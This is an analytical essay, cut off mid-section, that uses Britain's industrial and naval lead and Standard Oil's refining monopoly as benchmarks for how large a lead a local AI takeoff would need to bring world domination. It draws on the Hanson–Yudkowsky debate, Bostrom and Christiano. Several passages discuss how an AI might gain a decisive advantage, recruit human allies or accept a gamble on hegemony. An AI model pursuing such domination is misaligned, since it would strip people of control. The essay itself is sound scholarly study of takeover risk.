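# Historical Shares of Economic and Military Power as Benchmarks for a Local AI Takeoff

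## What is a local AI takeoff, and why compare it with the shares of past powers?

A local AI takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability within one actor that puts it far ahead of everyone else. The actor might be a company, a government or a single AI system. In a global takeoff, capability rises quickly across many actors and none pulls far ahead. Either would change the world economy a great deal, but a local takeoff could also let one actor dominate all the others. To judge that prospect, people often look at how far ahead the leading powers of the past were.

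Four such leads make useful precedents, though none of the leaders ended up ruling the world. Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it led the world in manufacturing for part of the nineteenth century. Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, dominated American oil refining. The United States came out of the Second World War with the world's largest economy, while much of its rivals' industry lay in ruins. It was also the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949.

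### The 2008 debate

The distinction between local and global takeoff goes back to a late 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their slang for an AI rapidly becoming more capable by repeatedly improving its own design. Hanson said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

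Hanson expected fast growth. Yudkowsky sketched the future he thought Hanson had in mind, and although he admitted the sketch might be a caricature, it is a fair description of a global takeoff. In it, a large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and skills. The improvements come from the economy as a whole because no single system can make them all, and the gains spread through trading partners, suppliers and owners. Growth still compounds, but with a much shorter doubling time. Near the end of the debate Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

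Their reasons concerned how easily improvements spread from one AI project to another. Yudkowsky argued that AIs built on different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned, so each system would keep its own improvements and the further improvements built on them. Hanson answered that new technologies always start out in incompatible varieties and then converge on standards, after which groups that share content outperform those that start from scratch alone. He thought one project could pull far ahead only if AI depended on many powerful insights, close together, into architecture, the overall design of a system. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that would be far from enough. In *The Age of Em*, a later book that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson wrote that high-level architecture had made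 only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research.

A local takeoff need not be fast. Yudkowsky said that the argument works as well for a foom lasting two years as for one lasting a week, and he still called it local. But speed affects whether a takeoff stays local, because a slower rise gives others time to start their own. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a recent essay on how an actor might use AI to achieve world domination, notes that the early debate imagined hand-written programs that could revise themselves in hours. Large language models need long training runs, so the essay expects a takeoff of months to years, with several projects rising together and none holding a massive lead.

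### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

The usual terms for where a local takeoff might lead come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to win the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction.

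A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces would qualify, so a singleton need not come from a local takeoff. The route that concerns AI is one where an agency gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to stop others from catching up.

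*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary and discussion of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes how Bostrom approaches the question of how large a lead would be enough. He considers the gap between the leading project and the next, which a faster takeoff widens and the diffusion of ideas narrows. In his historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. These examples measure the lead in time but don't show how much of the world the leader must hold.

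### What a benchmark supplies

A historical benchmark is meant to fill that gap by pairing the size of an actor's share with what happened next. If an actor tried to dominate and failed, its share was not sufficient under the conditions of the time. If it succeeded, its share was sufficient under those conditions, though a smaller one might have been too. Four precedents cannot establish a threshold, but they can show that some shares that sound impressive do not bring control of the world by themselves.

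How much power a given share implies depends on what is being measured. Hanson preferred to measure an AI's power by its total capacity to do things, "something like economic product", because that seemed the simplest overall metric. He reasoned that, since there are about ten billion people to the nearest power of ten, anything able to take over the world must be roughly ten billion times bigger than one human. Output is a sensible measure for an actor that plans to outproduce everyone else or buy what it needs. Market share is a much narrower measure, since a company can hold nearly all of one market and have little power outside it. A share of the world's weapons is narrower still, and it translates into power differently, because a rival with a small fraction of the warheads may still be able to retaliate with more damage than any leader would accept.

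Some authors treat economic output as a route to military power. *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most the leading countries' output would dwarf that of the countries behind them. Robot factories would then use the surplus to make missile interceptors and drones by the million or billion. That may be right, but converting output into weapons takes time and factories, so a country could gain a large share of output before it has a matching share of military power.

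A power's share depends as much on who is counted as part of it as on the total. Britain can be counted alone or with its empire, and the United States alone or with its allies. The same question came up when the reading group discussed the Spanish conquests in the Americas. One commenter offered them as a case of decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men had twice defeated empires of millions. Another replied that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spanish, which makes the winning side far larger. A third pointed out that an AI could find human allies too. It is also hard to decide whom to count when different parties control copies of the same AI program. KatjaGrace notes that all the copies together might outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Similarly, a company that supplies most of the world's AI does not necessarily control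 most of what that AI does.

A plain share is the most familiar measure, but it compresses differences at the top of the scale. The ratio of a power's share s to everyone else's combined share, s/(1−s), shows them better.

| Share | Ratio to the rest | Share if the leader doubles and the rest stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% |

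Raising the leader's share from 25% to 50% triples the ratio of its share to everyone else's, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the ratio by eleven, although the share rises by only nine points. The ratio is also easier to calculate with, because any gain in the leader's productivity relative to everyone else multiplies it directly. The 50% point, where the leader equals all others combined, is of special interest in some models of growth.

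The ratio treats everyone else as a single opponent. Suppose one country holds 25% of world output and fifteen others hold 5% each. Together the fifteen produce three times as much as the leader, but the leader produces five times as much as any one of them. Which comparison matters depends on whether the fifteen would combine.

A lead in time is a different kind of quantity, and the advantage it gives depends on the pace of growth. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of T months makes the leader 2^(T/D) times as capable as a follower on the same path. Yudkowsky described Hanson's expected future as one in which the economy doubles every month instead of every sixteen years. At the sixteen-year pace, a one-year lead makes the leader about 4% larger. At the monthly pace, it makes the leader 4,096 times as large. This is why Bostrom could argue that a project starting just behind the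 front-runner might still be far inferior when the front-runner reaches superintelligence. The arithmetic assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader, but followers have usually closed such gaps by copying.

For a monopoly, lead time is the only one of these measures that is very informative. A monopoly's share is 100% whether its nearest rival is a month or a century behind, and the ratio of that share to everyone else's is not finite.

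### The billion-dollar team

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, analyzed the question quantitatively in a guest text for the reading group. He argued that new technologies rarely give a small group control of the world. The group usually sells or leases its invention, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. If the group keeps the invention to itself, it still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technological lead outweighs its small size. In wartime, he expected coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. So anyone who predicts that AI will give a small group a decisive advantage has to explain why AI is unusual.

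Abrupt gains in productivity are the main explanation Bostrom offers, and Christiano asked how big they would have to be. A team that spends $1 billion and at first produces output worth about as much would produce $10 trillion if it became 10,000 times as productive. World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion at market exchange rates, so the ratio of the team's output to the rest of the world's would be 1 to 8, giving it about 11% of the combined total. The team would need to become 80,000 times as productive to match everyone else combined, and about 720,000 times to reach 9 to 1. These multiples are for a world whose output otherwise stays constant, but the rest of the world would probably be improving its own AI in the meantime.

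Christiano first said the team would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump to outcompete the rest of the world, then conceded in the comments that this would leave it with only "a modest fraction of total output". If his first figure was too low, that strengthens his case, because he already thought a 10,000-fold jump conceivable but unlikely.

A commenter called diegocaleiro objected that the requirement was too strong, because a project does not need half of the world's output if it can control a small, well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere. It might also steal faster than the world economy grows, instead of producing anything itself.

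Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He argued that theft works only for an actor that is better at it than everyone else. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, which also requires large investments in people and equipment. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by governments than to plunder the world without serious consequences.

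The objection still holds in part. It depends on which total the share is measured against, and there is no reason to think that output is the right total for every path to power. But most of a smaller total is easier to hold only if its present owners can be dislodged, and armies exist to prevent that. Christiano saw more promise in a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity abruptly went from a minor resource to the most valuable one on earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Its ratio to the rest of the world would rise from 1:9,999 to 9:1, a factor of about 90,000, without the company producing anything more than before. He thought this was not too likely either. The change would have to be fast and surprise nearly everyone, since investors and governments who saw it coming would buy or build the same capacity.

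### Capacity and decision

An actor that is able to dominate the world may choose not to. Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2008, when he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local entity the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not the entity takes it. Bostrom also separates the question of whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage from the question of whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton.

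*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* rejects the separation of ability from will. It calls an advantage decisive only if the actor has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. In the essay's example, a terrorist group might be willing to release a weapon that killed 99% of humanity but a democracy would not, so the same weapon could be decisive for one and useless to the other. Including will is reasonable for forecasting, because a threat that nobody believes gives little power, but it is less helpful for interpreting history. A leading power that did not dominate may have lacked the means or held back, and only a lack of means is evidence that its share was too small.

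Past restraint may also be a poor guide to how an AI would act. One commenter in the reading group imagined the United States facing even odds of world hegemony and destruction, and thought it would probably have declined the gamble, while an AI that wasn't risk-averse might accept. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. If people keep control of the AI, though, a government or company still makes the choice, with much the same fears as earlier ones had.

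## How large was Britain's industrial lead, and what did it bring?

Even at its peak, industrial Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output. Its share of manufacturing was larger, and its shares of coal, iron and cotton were larger still. Anyone who cites Britain as a precedent for AI therefore has to choose among shares that range from 9% to more than half.

### Output, manufacturing, and coal and iron

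The best-known long-run estimates of world output, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, give Britain about 1% of the total in 1500, 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913. *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* (McCloskey 2009) cites Maddison's figures of 31.4 million people and an average income of $3,190 (in 1990 dollars) for the United Kingdom in 1870. Together they imply output of about $100 billion, out of a world total that Maddison puts at about $1.1 trillion. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1870, a figure that recurs in arguments about AI and growth.

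Another economic historian, Paul Bairoch, estimated shares of manufacturing alone. In his estimates, which Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) reprints, Britain's share rises and falls much more steeply.

| Year | Share of world output (Maddison) | Share of world manufacturing (Bairoch) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1% | – |
| 1700 | 3% | – |
| 1750 | – | 1.9% |
| 1800 | – | 4.3% |
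| 1820 | 5% | – |
| 1830 | – | 9.5% |
| 1860 | – | 19.9% |
| 1870 | 9% | – |
| 1880 | – | 22.9% |
| 1900 | – | 18.5% |
| 1913 | 8% | 13.6% |

Britain's shares were highest in single industries. Kennedy reports that around 1860 Britain produced 53% of the world's iron and 50% of its coal and lignite, and consumed just under half of its raw cotton.

These measures differ mainly in what they leave out. Total output includes farming, which employed most of the world's people, many of them in China and India. Maddison also adjusts for price differences between countries, using purchasing power parity, which gives more weight to poor countries where food and labour were cheap. In 1870 Britain had about 2.5% of the world's population and 9% of world output, so its average income was more than three times the world average.

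Manufacturing figures exclude farming but include goods made by hand, so China counts as a very large manufacturer for much of the century. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts China's share of world manufacturing in 1860 at 19.7%, almost exactly the same as Britain's. Britain's shares are highest in coal, iron and cotton because it had transformed those industries first.

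Coal and iron output are the easiest to compare across countries because they are measured by weight, but estimates still vary. The Victorian Web puts Britain's share of the world's coal output at perhaps two-thirds in the middle of the century. Kennedy's lower figure may be for a slightly later date, and it includes lignite, a low-grade coal that Germany and Austria mined in quantity. The Victorian Web also puts Britain's share of all manufactures in 1840 at somewhat under a third, far above what Bairoch's figures imply for that year, probably because it gives less weight to handmade goods.

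Bairoch had to estimate how much cloth, pottery and ironware Chinese and Indian households produced, because nobody recorded it at the time. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, a textbook that prints his figures per head of population, calls the data "far from perfect" but accepts the basic trends. Maddison's estimates are weakest before 1870, where Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, says they contain a large amount of "guesstimation". The earliest figures in the two series are also hard to reconcile. Bairoch gives Britain 1.9% of world manufacturing in 1750, less than the 3% of total world output that Maddison gives it in 1700, which is odd for a country that already exported a lot of cloth.

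Historians also disagree about when British growth sped up. McCloskey argues that Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, whose figures underlie Maddison's, missed progress in industries such as glass, chemicals and shoemaking. Because better income data begin in 1855, faster growth before then would mean that Britain started from a lower level than Crafts and Harley think. The dispute therefore affects Britain's share in 1700 more than its share at the peak. At their peaks, Britain's shares were probably under a tenth of world output, over a fifth of manufacturing, and about half of coal and iron. As ratios to the rest of the world, these are 1 to 10, 1 to 3.4 and roughly 1 to 1.

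Including the empire raises Britain's share of world output much more than its share of manufacturing. In Maddison's estimates, India's economy was larger than Britain's in 1870, and the two together produced about a fifth of world output. Adding South Asia raises Britain's 1880 manufacturing share only from 22.9% to 25.7%, because South Asia's own share had fallen from 19.7% in 1800 to 2.8%. Most of India's output fed the people who produced it, so Britain could not use that output as it used its own.

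### Naval supremacy

Britain's most valuable advantage was the Royal Navy, which was supreme before Britain gained most of its industrial lead. The economic historian Patrick O'Brien notes in *The Governance of Globalization* (2003) that when the powers met at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to settle Europe's affairs after defeating Napoleon, Britain had the largest navy in the world, but its industrial revolution was only half complete. Its economy was still small by world standards.

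O'Brien's explanation is that Britain was unusually good at taxing and borrowing. Between 1688 and 1815, its real spending on the army and navy rose fifteenfold while domestic product rose threefold, so the armed forces' share of the economy rose about fivefold. France, Spain and the Netherlands could not keep up because their rulers found their older tax systems almost impossible to reform. Britain, with about 5% of world output, thus became the leading sea power by spending a larger share of its output on its navy than its rivals could.

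Britain also benefited because fleet size matters a great deal in naval war. In *Sea Power*, Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017) model a naval contest between two countries with fleets of size N₁ and N₂. The first country's chance of winning is N₁^θ/(N₁^θ + N₂^θ), where a higher θ means that size matters more. A fleet twice as large as its opponent wins 80% of the time if θ is 2, and about 70% of the time if θ is 1.2. They assume that θ is higher at sea than on land because ships on the open sea have nowhere to shelter from a stronger fleet. Naval power does seem to be more concentrated than land power. By their count, China had the largest army in 2017, with about 11% of the world total, while the United States had almost 35% of the world's naval power.

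For much of the period from 1700 to 1850, the Royal Navy was about as strong as the next two navies together, and nobody seriously contested its supremacy for half a century after 1815. Steam and armour then made wooden warships obsolete, including Britain's, which gave rivals a reason to build. Britain began a new building programme in 1884 in response to French construction. With the Naval Defence Act of 1889, it formally adopted the two-power standard, committing itself to keep as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined.

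The standard was meant to protect Britain against the most likely coalition, but it was expensive to maintain. If France and Russia each built one more battleship, Britain had to build two. Koyama and colleagues think that the Act and the programme that followed encouraged rivals to build more instead of deterring them. The six largest navies became more equal in total warship displacement between 1886 and 1913, according to their data. After the First World War, Britain gave up the standard and accepted equality with the United States.

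The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson used a stricter test to decide which states had led the world. According to Rasler and Thompson's *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, a state counts as a global power if it has at least 10% of all ocean-going naval strength and uses it beyond its own region. It counts as a world power if it has at least 50%. For the earliest period, Modelski and Thompson counted armed ocean-going ships owned by states. From 1655 they counted ships of the line, the heavy sailing warships that fought in fleet battles, and over time they raised the minimum number of guns a ship needed to be counted. For 1816 to 1945 they gave equal weight to ship counts and naval spending, so that a sudden change in ship design would not distort the index. Of the nine global powers since 1494, only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the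 United States reached 50%.

This is a harder test than the two-power standard. A navy as large as the next two combined has half of those three countries' ships, but less than half of the world's, because other countries have ships too.

Modelski and Thompson's 50% line, however, is a definition, not a finding that control begins there. Rasler and Thompson describe it as close to a monopoly, although a state with half the total only matches the others combined. They also say that a high concentration of power makes strong leadership possible without guaranteeing it. In their data for the British and American periods, rapid growth in the newest industries came first, followed by economic leadership and a somewhat longer naval lead. This is good evidence that industry helped to sustain sea power, but it covers only two leaders and does not show how much a leader could make others do. Mandle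 (2025) requires only that a world leader have superior military and economic abilities, not overwhelming strength.

The dates also make it hard to link sea power closely to share of production. Rasler and Thompson date the end of Britain's second period as a world power to 1850, about thirty years before its share of world manufacturing peaked.

### The limits of British power in Europe

The other great powers of Europe relied mainly on armies, against which the Royal Navy could do little. Britain had needed four coalitions to defeat France. It paid for Austrian, Prussian and Russian troops and supplied most of the ships. O'Brien argues that the other governments at the Congress of Vienna recognised Britain's lead in trade, finance and naval power, but none looked to it to direct Europe. They intended to rebuild their own finances and armies, and they supported the restored French monarchy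 partly to keep Britain in check through a balance of power.

Rasler and Thompson borrow the historian Ludwig Dehio's explanation for why no state dominated Europe for long. Whenever one came close, others at the edges of the continent brought in resources from outside it. An eastern power supplied soldiers, and a western one supplied ships and the profits of overseas trade. Britain was the western power in the wars against Napoleon and later against Germany. It could help prevent another state from dominating Europe, but it needed allies with large armies even for that. It did not stop Prussia from defeating France in 1870–71 and uniting Germany, which became Britain's most dangerous rival.

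### Empire, trade rules and the question of hegemony

Britain's power was much greater outside Europe. Britain took over most of India, fought two wars to keep China open to the opium that officials in British India taxed, and used gunboats or the threat of them against the Ottoman Empire and Siam. O'Brien says South American governments found British pressure on trade "irresistible". London also became the centre of world finance, and foreign governments and banks held sterling as a reserve.

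Many scholars conclude that Britain was a hegemon, a state that leads strongly enough to set most international rules without ruling the other states. Their main example is trade. Middlebury's *British and American Hegemony Compared*, a summary of an essay by the political scientist David Lake, describes the theory of hegemonic stability. This theory holds that countries open their markets when one economic power leads and close them when it weakens. Britain seems to fit the theory, since tariffs fell as it rose and protectionism returned after 1870, when its relative decline began.

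O'Brien calls this "theory without history". Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, to settle a domestic political conflict, and its ministers did not claim to be serving the world economy. The trade treaties came later, and their main effect lasted about three decades. France, Prussia, Austria and Russia lowered their tariffs because they wanted cheaper food, more revenue and fewer wars, and because British success impressed them. When they raised tariffs again, Britain kept its own market open and hoped others would follow its example. It called no international congress and made no threats.

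The timing also gives O'Brien some support. By Bairoch's figures, Britain's share of manufacturing was still rising in the 1870s, when other countries were already returning to protection. A defender of the theory could answer that rivals were gaining on Britain in other ways, but would then have to specify which kind of lead the theory is about.

He makes a similar case about money. The Bank of England kept the pound convertible into gold at a fixed rate from 1819 to 1914, but it was a private corporation that accepted no responsibility for the world's monetary system. It influenced central banks mainly in the colonies and in Britain's close trading partners. Other countries adopted gold slowly and ran their currencies in different ways. British governments still had to balance their budgets despite the pound's international role. After the huge debts of the Napoleonic wars, Parliament was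 unwilling to approve heavy borrowing or new taxes, even as the growing empire gave Britain more territory to defend.

O'Brien argues that American power since 1941 differs in kind from Britain's, because the United States set out to make rules for other states and had the money and force to uphold them. In *The Myth of Anglophone Succession*, a shorter version of the argument, O'Brien suggests "primacy" as a better word for Britain's position.

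One weakness in this case is that much of his evidence concerns what Britain chose not to do. Britain could have threatened to close its large open market to countries that raised their tariffs, but voters rejected the protectionist campaigns that would have made such threats possible. Its governments also balanced their budgets partly out of political belief. A British government with other ideas might have got more out of the same share of world output.

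O'Brien's own history also includes a case of Britain upholding a rule against other great powers. In 1823 President James Monroe declared the Americas closed to further European colonisation, which the United States could not have enforced alone. The Royal Navy in effect enforced the declaration, and O'Brien says the European powers had no option but to comply. Koyama and colleagues add that Britain suppressed piracy, which benefited other countries' merchants as well as its own.

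O'Brien probably also overstates the burden of empire. Indian taxpayers paid most of the cost of the Indian Army, and Britain sent Indian troops to fight in China and Egypt. The sociologist Julian Go questions the contrast between Britain and the United States. According to Hyslop's *Comparative Historical Sociology and Transnational History*, Go argues that the two powers developed along very similar lines, and that both exercised imperial power while often denying that they were empires.

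"Primacy" describes Britain's position among the great powers: Britain could outbid or blockade them but could seldom command them. The word is too mild for what Britain did in India and China.

### How others caught up

Well before Britain's industrial lead reached its height, Parliament tried to stop British techniques from leaving the country. A law of 1718 made it an offence to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools and machines for making cotton and linen, and in the 1780s it extended the controls to ironworking equipment.

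The bans were hard to enforce because a mechanic could carry a design in his head. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium by the end of the 1790s. Others smuggled out parts and drawings. Meanwhile, British machine makers wanted to supply foreign customers themselves. Parliament lifted the restrictions on skilled workers in 1824, soon began to license some machinery exports, and repealed the remaining ban in 1843.

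Britain's lead grew for decades after the bans ended, which suggests that the bans were not what kept it ahead. The growth is clearer in Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, which set Britain in 1900 at 100, than in the world shares.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| 1860 | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| 1880 | 87 | 38 | 25 |
| 1900 | 100 | 69 | 52 |
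| 1913 | 115 | 126 | 85 |

Britain produced 1.8 times as much per head as the United States in 1830 and three times as much in 1860. Access to the machines was evidently not enough for followers to catch up, because they also needed coal, railways, capital, customers and people who could run a factory, all of which took time to assemble. The gap narrowed after 1860, but Britain's share of world manufacturing kept rising until about 1880 because China and South Asia were losing share faster than Britain's industrial rivals were gaining it. The combined share of China and South Asia fell from 28.3% in 1860 to 15.3% in 1880.

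The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, when the American share of world manufacturing rose from 14.7% to 23.6%. Since Britain had only just drawn level with China in 1860, it was the world's largest manufacturer for little more than thirty years. It is less certain when the United States overtook Britain in total output. O'Brien says that American output exceeded that of Britain, France and Germany combined shortly after the Civil War ended in 1865. In Maddison's estimates, the American economy was only about as large as Britain's in 1870.

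American factories were ahead in efficiency even earlier. Works in Progress' *The Decline and Fall of Britain* puts American industry's output per worker 50% above Britain's in 1870 and at twice the British level by the eve of the First World War. Britain still had higher industrial output per head of population in 1870 because a much larger fraction of Americans worked on farms. As they moved into industry, the efficiency of American factories counted for more in the national totals.

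Britain's economy was also slowing down. Growth in its output per head fell from about 2% a year to little more than 1% between 1873 and 1899, and then to 0.84% a year up to 1914. DeLong (1996), in *Slouching Towards Utopia?*, treats this slowdown as a large part of why the United States became the world's leading economy. McCloskey objects to describing the rise of other countries as a British decline, since they were borrowing techniques much as Europe had once done. British income per head grew by more than half between 1870 and 1913, even as the country's share of world output fell.

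The slowdown is harder to explain. Rasler and Thompson think that pioneers usually lose their lead because their first industries run out of easy improvements, while owners and workers with a stake in the old methods are slow to adopt new ones. They argue that the next round of innovation, in steel, chemicals and electrical goods, centred on the United States. They disagree with Kennedy about the importance of strategic overstretch, in which a leader takes on more commitments than it can afford. They think Britain's commitments became too expensive because its economy was already losing ground. O'Brien's account of tight Victorian budgets supports their view, since it suggests that military spending is unlikely to have caused the early part of the slowdown.

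Some countries, including China and India, did not catch up with Britain. In 1913 Bairoch's index of industrial output per head was 115 for Britain, 3 for China and 2 for India. Economic historians call this gap between the industrial countries and the rest the Great Divergence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, discusses whether AI could cause another. In the first divergence, Britain shared its lead with other industrial countries. Europe and the United States together made about 86% of the world's manufactures in 1900, and Britain made less than a quarter of that. Hanson also sees Britain as a first mover whose gains spread to others.

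Germany's case shows that a lead of decades can give little protection against a larger country. In 1913 Germany's index of industrial output per head was 85, about where Britain's had been in 1880, so Germany was some 33 years behind. But it had nearly 50% more people than Britain, and it made 14.8% of the world's manufactures, compared with Britain's 13.6%.

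## What did Standard Oil's share of American refining let it do?

At its height Standard Oil controlled about nine-tenths of American oil refining, a larger share than Britain held even in coal or iron. But Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, estimate that the whole oil industry, from the wells to the shops that sold lamp oil, made up only 1.25% of American net national product in 1879. Nine-tenths of that is about 1.1%, and Standard's real share was smaller, because other firms pumped the crude oil and did most of the retailing. The American economy was about a tenth of the world's, so Standard produced at most about a thousandth of world output.

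### A tenth, nine-tenths, two-thirds

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. John Archbold, later one of its senior executives, testified that it did about 10% of the country's refining at its founding. By 1879, Standard and the refiners allied with it did 90% to 95%. McGee's *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958) takes both figures from the record of the antitrust case that ended in 1911, and warns that the exact meaning of the 1879 figure is unclear. Williamson and colleagues give Standard's share of refining capacity from 1880 on.

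| Year | Share of US refining | Ratio to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 1880 | 90–95% | 9 to 1 or more |
| 1884 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 1899 | 82% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 1906 | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 1911 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |

Standard kept growing while its share fell. American refineries produced about 8.5 times as much in 1909 as around 1879. If output was proportional to capacity, Standard's output grew about sixfold and its rivals' grew at least thirtyfold.

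Standard's share of crude production was always much lower than its share of refining. It pumped no oil until 1889, reached 33% of the American total in 1898 and fell to 11% by 1906, according to a defence exhibit that McGee cites. Much higher figures, such as 78% of the Appalachian field in 1911, count all the crude that Standard controlled through its pipelines, including crude pumped by others. Williamson and colleagues estimate that the three largest producers, including Standard, together pumped no more than a fifth of American crude in 1911.

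Standard's position was also weaker abroad than at home. Its main product was kerosene for lamps, and the United States exported about 70% of its kerosene around 1879 and 64% in 1909. In Europe and Asia, Standard competed with Russian kerosene from Baku, and later with Royal Dutch and Shell, which merged in 1907. Around 1900, Russia briefly produced more crude than the United States, and the two countries together produced nearly all the world's oil. Since their output was about equal, Standard's 82% share of American refining would correspond to roughly 40% of the world's.

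### How Standard built its share

Starting a refinery was cheap in the 1860s, and so many people did it that by the early 1870s American refineries could process about 40,000 barrels a day when demand was only 16,000.

Large refineries had lower costs. Doubling every dimension of a tank takes four times as much metal but gives eight times the volume, and a big plant needs few more operators than a small one. Vernon estimates in *The Standard Oil Story* that Standard and its predecessor firms raised production about twentyfold between 1865 and the end of 1872, and that their costs could have fallen by more than 85%. The cost estimate seems too high. If a vessel's cost depended only on its surface area, one with twenty times the volume would cut unit costs by about 63%, and part of Standard's growth came from buying small refineries.

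Large shipments also got lower freight rates. From 1868 railroads gave Rockefeller's firm rebates, which returned part of the listed rate. *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012) repeats an example from Lake Shore Railroad executives, who said that an oil car took thirty days to go from Cleveland to New York and back in mixed trains. With sixty carloads a day, the railroad could run whole trains of oil and cut the trip to ten days. It would then need 600 cars instead of 1,800, reducing its investment from $900,000 to $300,000. Rockefeller's firm could not fill sixty cars a day alone, so it combined its shipments with those of other Cleveland refiners.

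In some later years Standard also received drawbacks, payments on oil that its competitors shipped. The most extreme version was the South Improvement scheme of 1871–72, in which the major railroads offered special terms to one large refiner in each of four refining centres. On a listed rate of $2.00 a barrel, the favoured refiner would get back 50 cents on each of its own barrels and another 50 cents on each barrel an independent shipped. If the two shipped equal amounts, the favoured refiner would pay a net $1.00 a barrel and the independent would pay $2.00.

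Oil producers revolted, and Pennsylvania suspended the scheme's charter in April 1872, before any oil had moved under it. By then Standard had bought most of its competitors in Cleveland. The Supreme Court later said it had bought all but three or four of the city's thirty-five to forty refineries, while McGee counted at least 17. Standard argued that the scheme could not have forced anyone to sell, since some purchases came before the railroads signed the contract in January 1872. Crane answers that the railroads and refiners had settled the terms in late 1871, and that Rockefeller himself cited the coming rates as a reason to sell. The scheme could put pressure on independents as long as they believed they would soon pay far more for freight.

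Standard often paid well for the refineries it bought. It employed many of the former owners and gave many of them shares, so they also gained from the higher profits that came with less competition. David Reighard sold Standard a refinery in 1886, and later sold it another in Pittsburgh and an unfinished one in Philadelphia. The later two had each cost $200,000 to $250,000, and he received about $1.27 million for them, nearly all in trust certificates at face value. Paying such prices removed rivals quickly, but it also rewarded people for building new refineries.

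Standard eventually bought 123 refineries, dismantled at least 75 and concentrated production in about 20 plants. A Cleveland refinery it bought in 1886 could process 200 barrels a day, while its plant at Whiting, Indiana, could process at least 25,000 by 1908.

*Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012) describes how Standard extended its control from refining to the pipelines that gathered oil from the wells, and then to the trunk lines that carried it to the East Coast. This made independent refiners vulnerable, since a refinery was worth little without crude. C. J. Castle, who owned the 200-barrel refinery in Cleveland, implied that he sold partly because he could not get oil from Standard's pipeline.

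The many plants also acted as one company. Observatory's *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company* is a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history, which did much to turn the public against Standard, but it describes the company's management with some admiration. From 1875 the allied refiners gave a central association irrevocable authority to buy their crude, sell their products and negotiate their freight. The president of one refinery testified that he had no control over his oil once it was made.

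### The dispute over predatory pricing

Tarbell and the government's lawyers thought that Standard had also relied on predatory pricing, selling below cost until rivals failed and then raising prices. The government alleged that Standard had done this in more than a hundred local markets. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, quotes a threat that Standard's agents made to dealers in South Bend, Washington. The agents said they would allow no more of a competitor's oil into the area unless it went on sale at half its actual cost.

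McGee argued that cutting prices to drive out rivals made little sense. A firm with 75% of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if costs are equal, it loses about three times as much in a price war. At 90%, it would lose nine times as much. The rivals can shut down, leave the leader to bear all the losses, and reopen when prices recover. Even if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy their plants. Buying a rival is cheaper than a price war and brings monopoly profits at once. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* adds that the predator must later raise prices enough to recover its losses without attracting new competitors.

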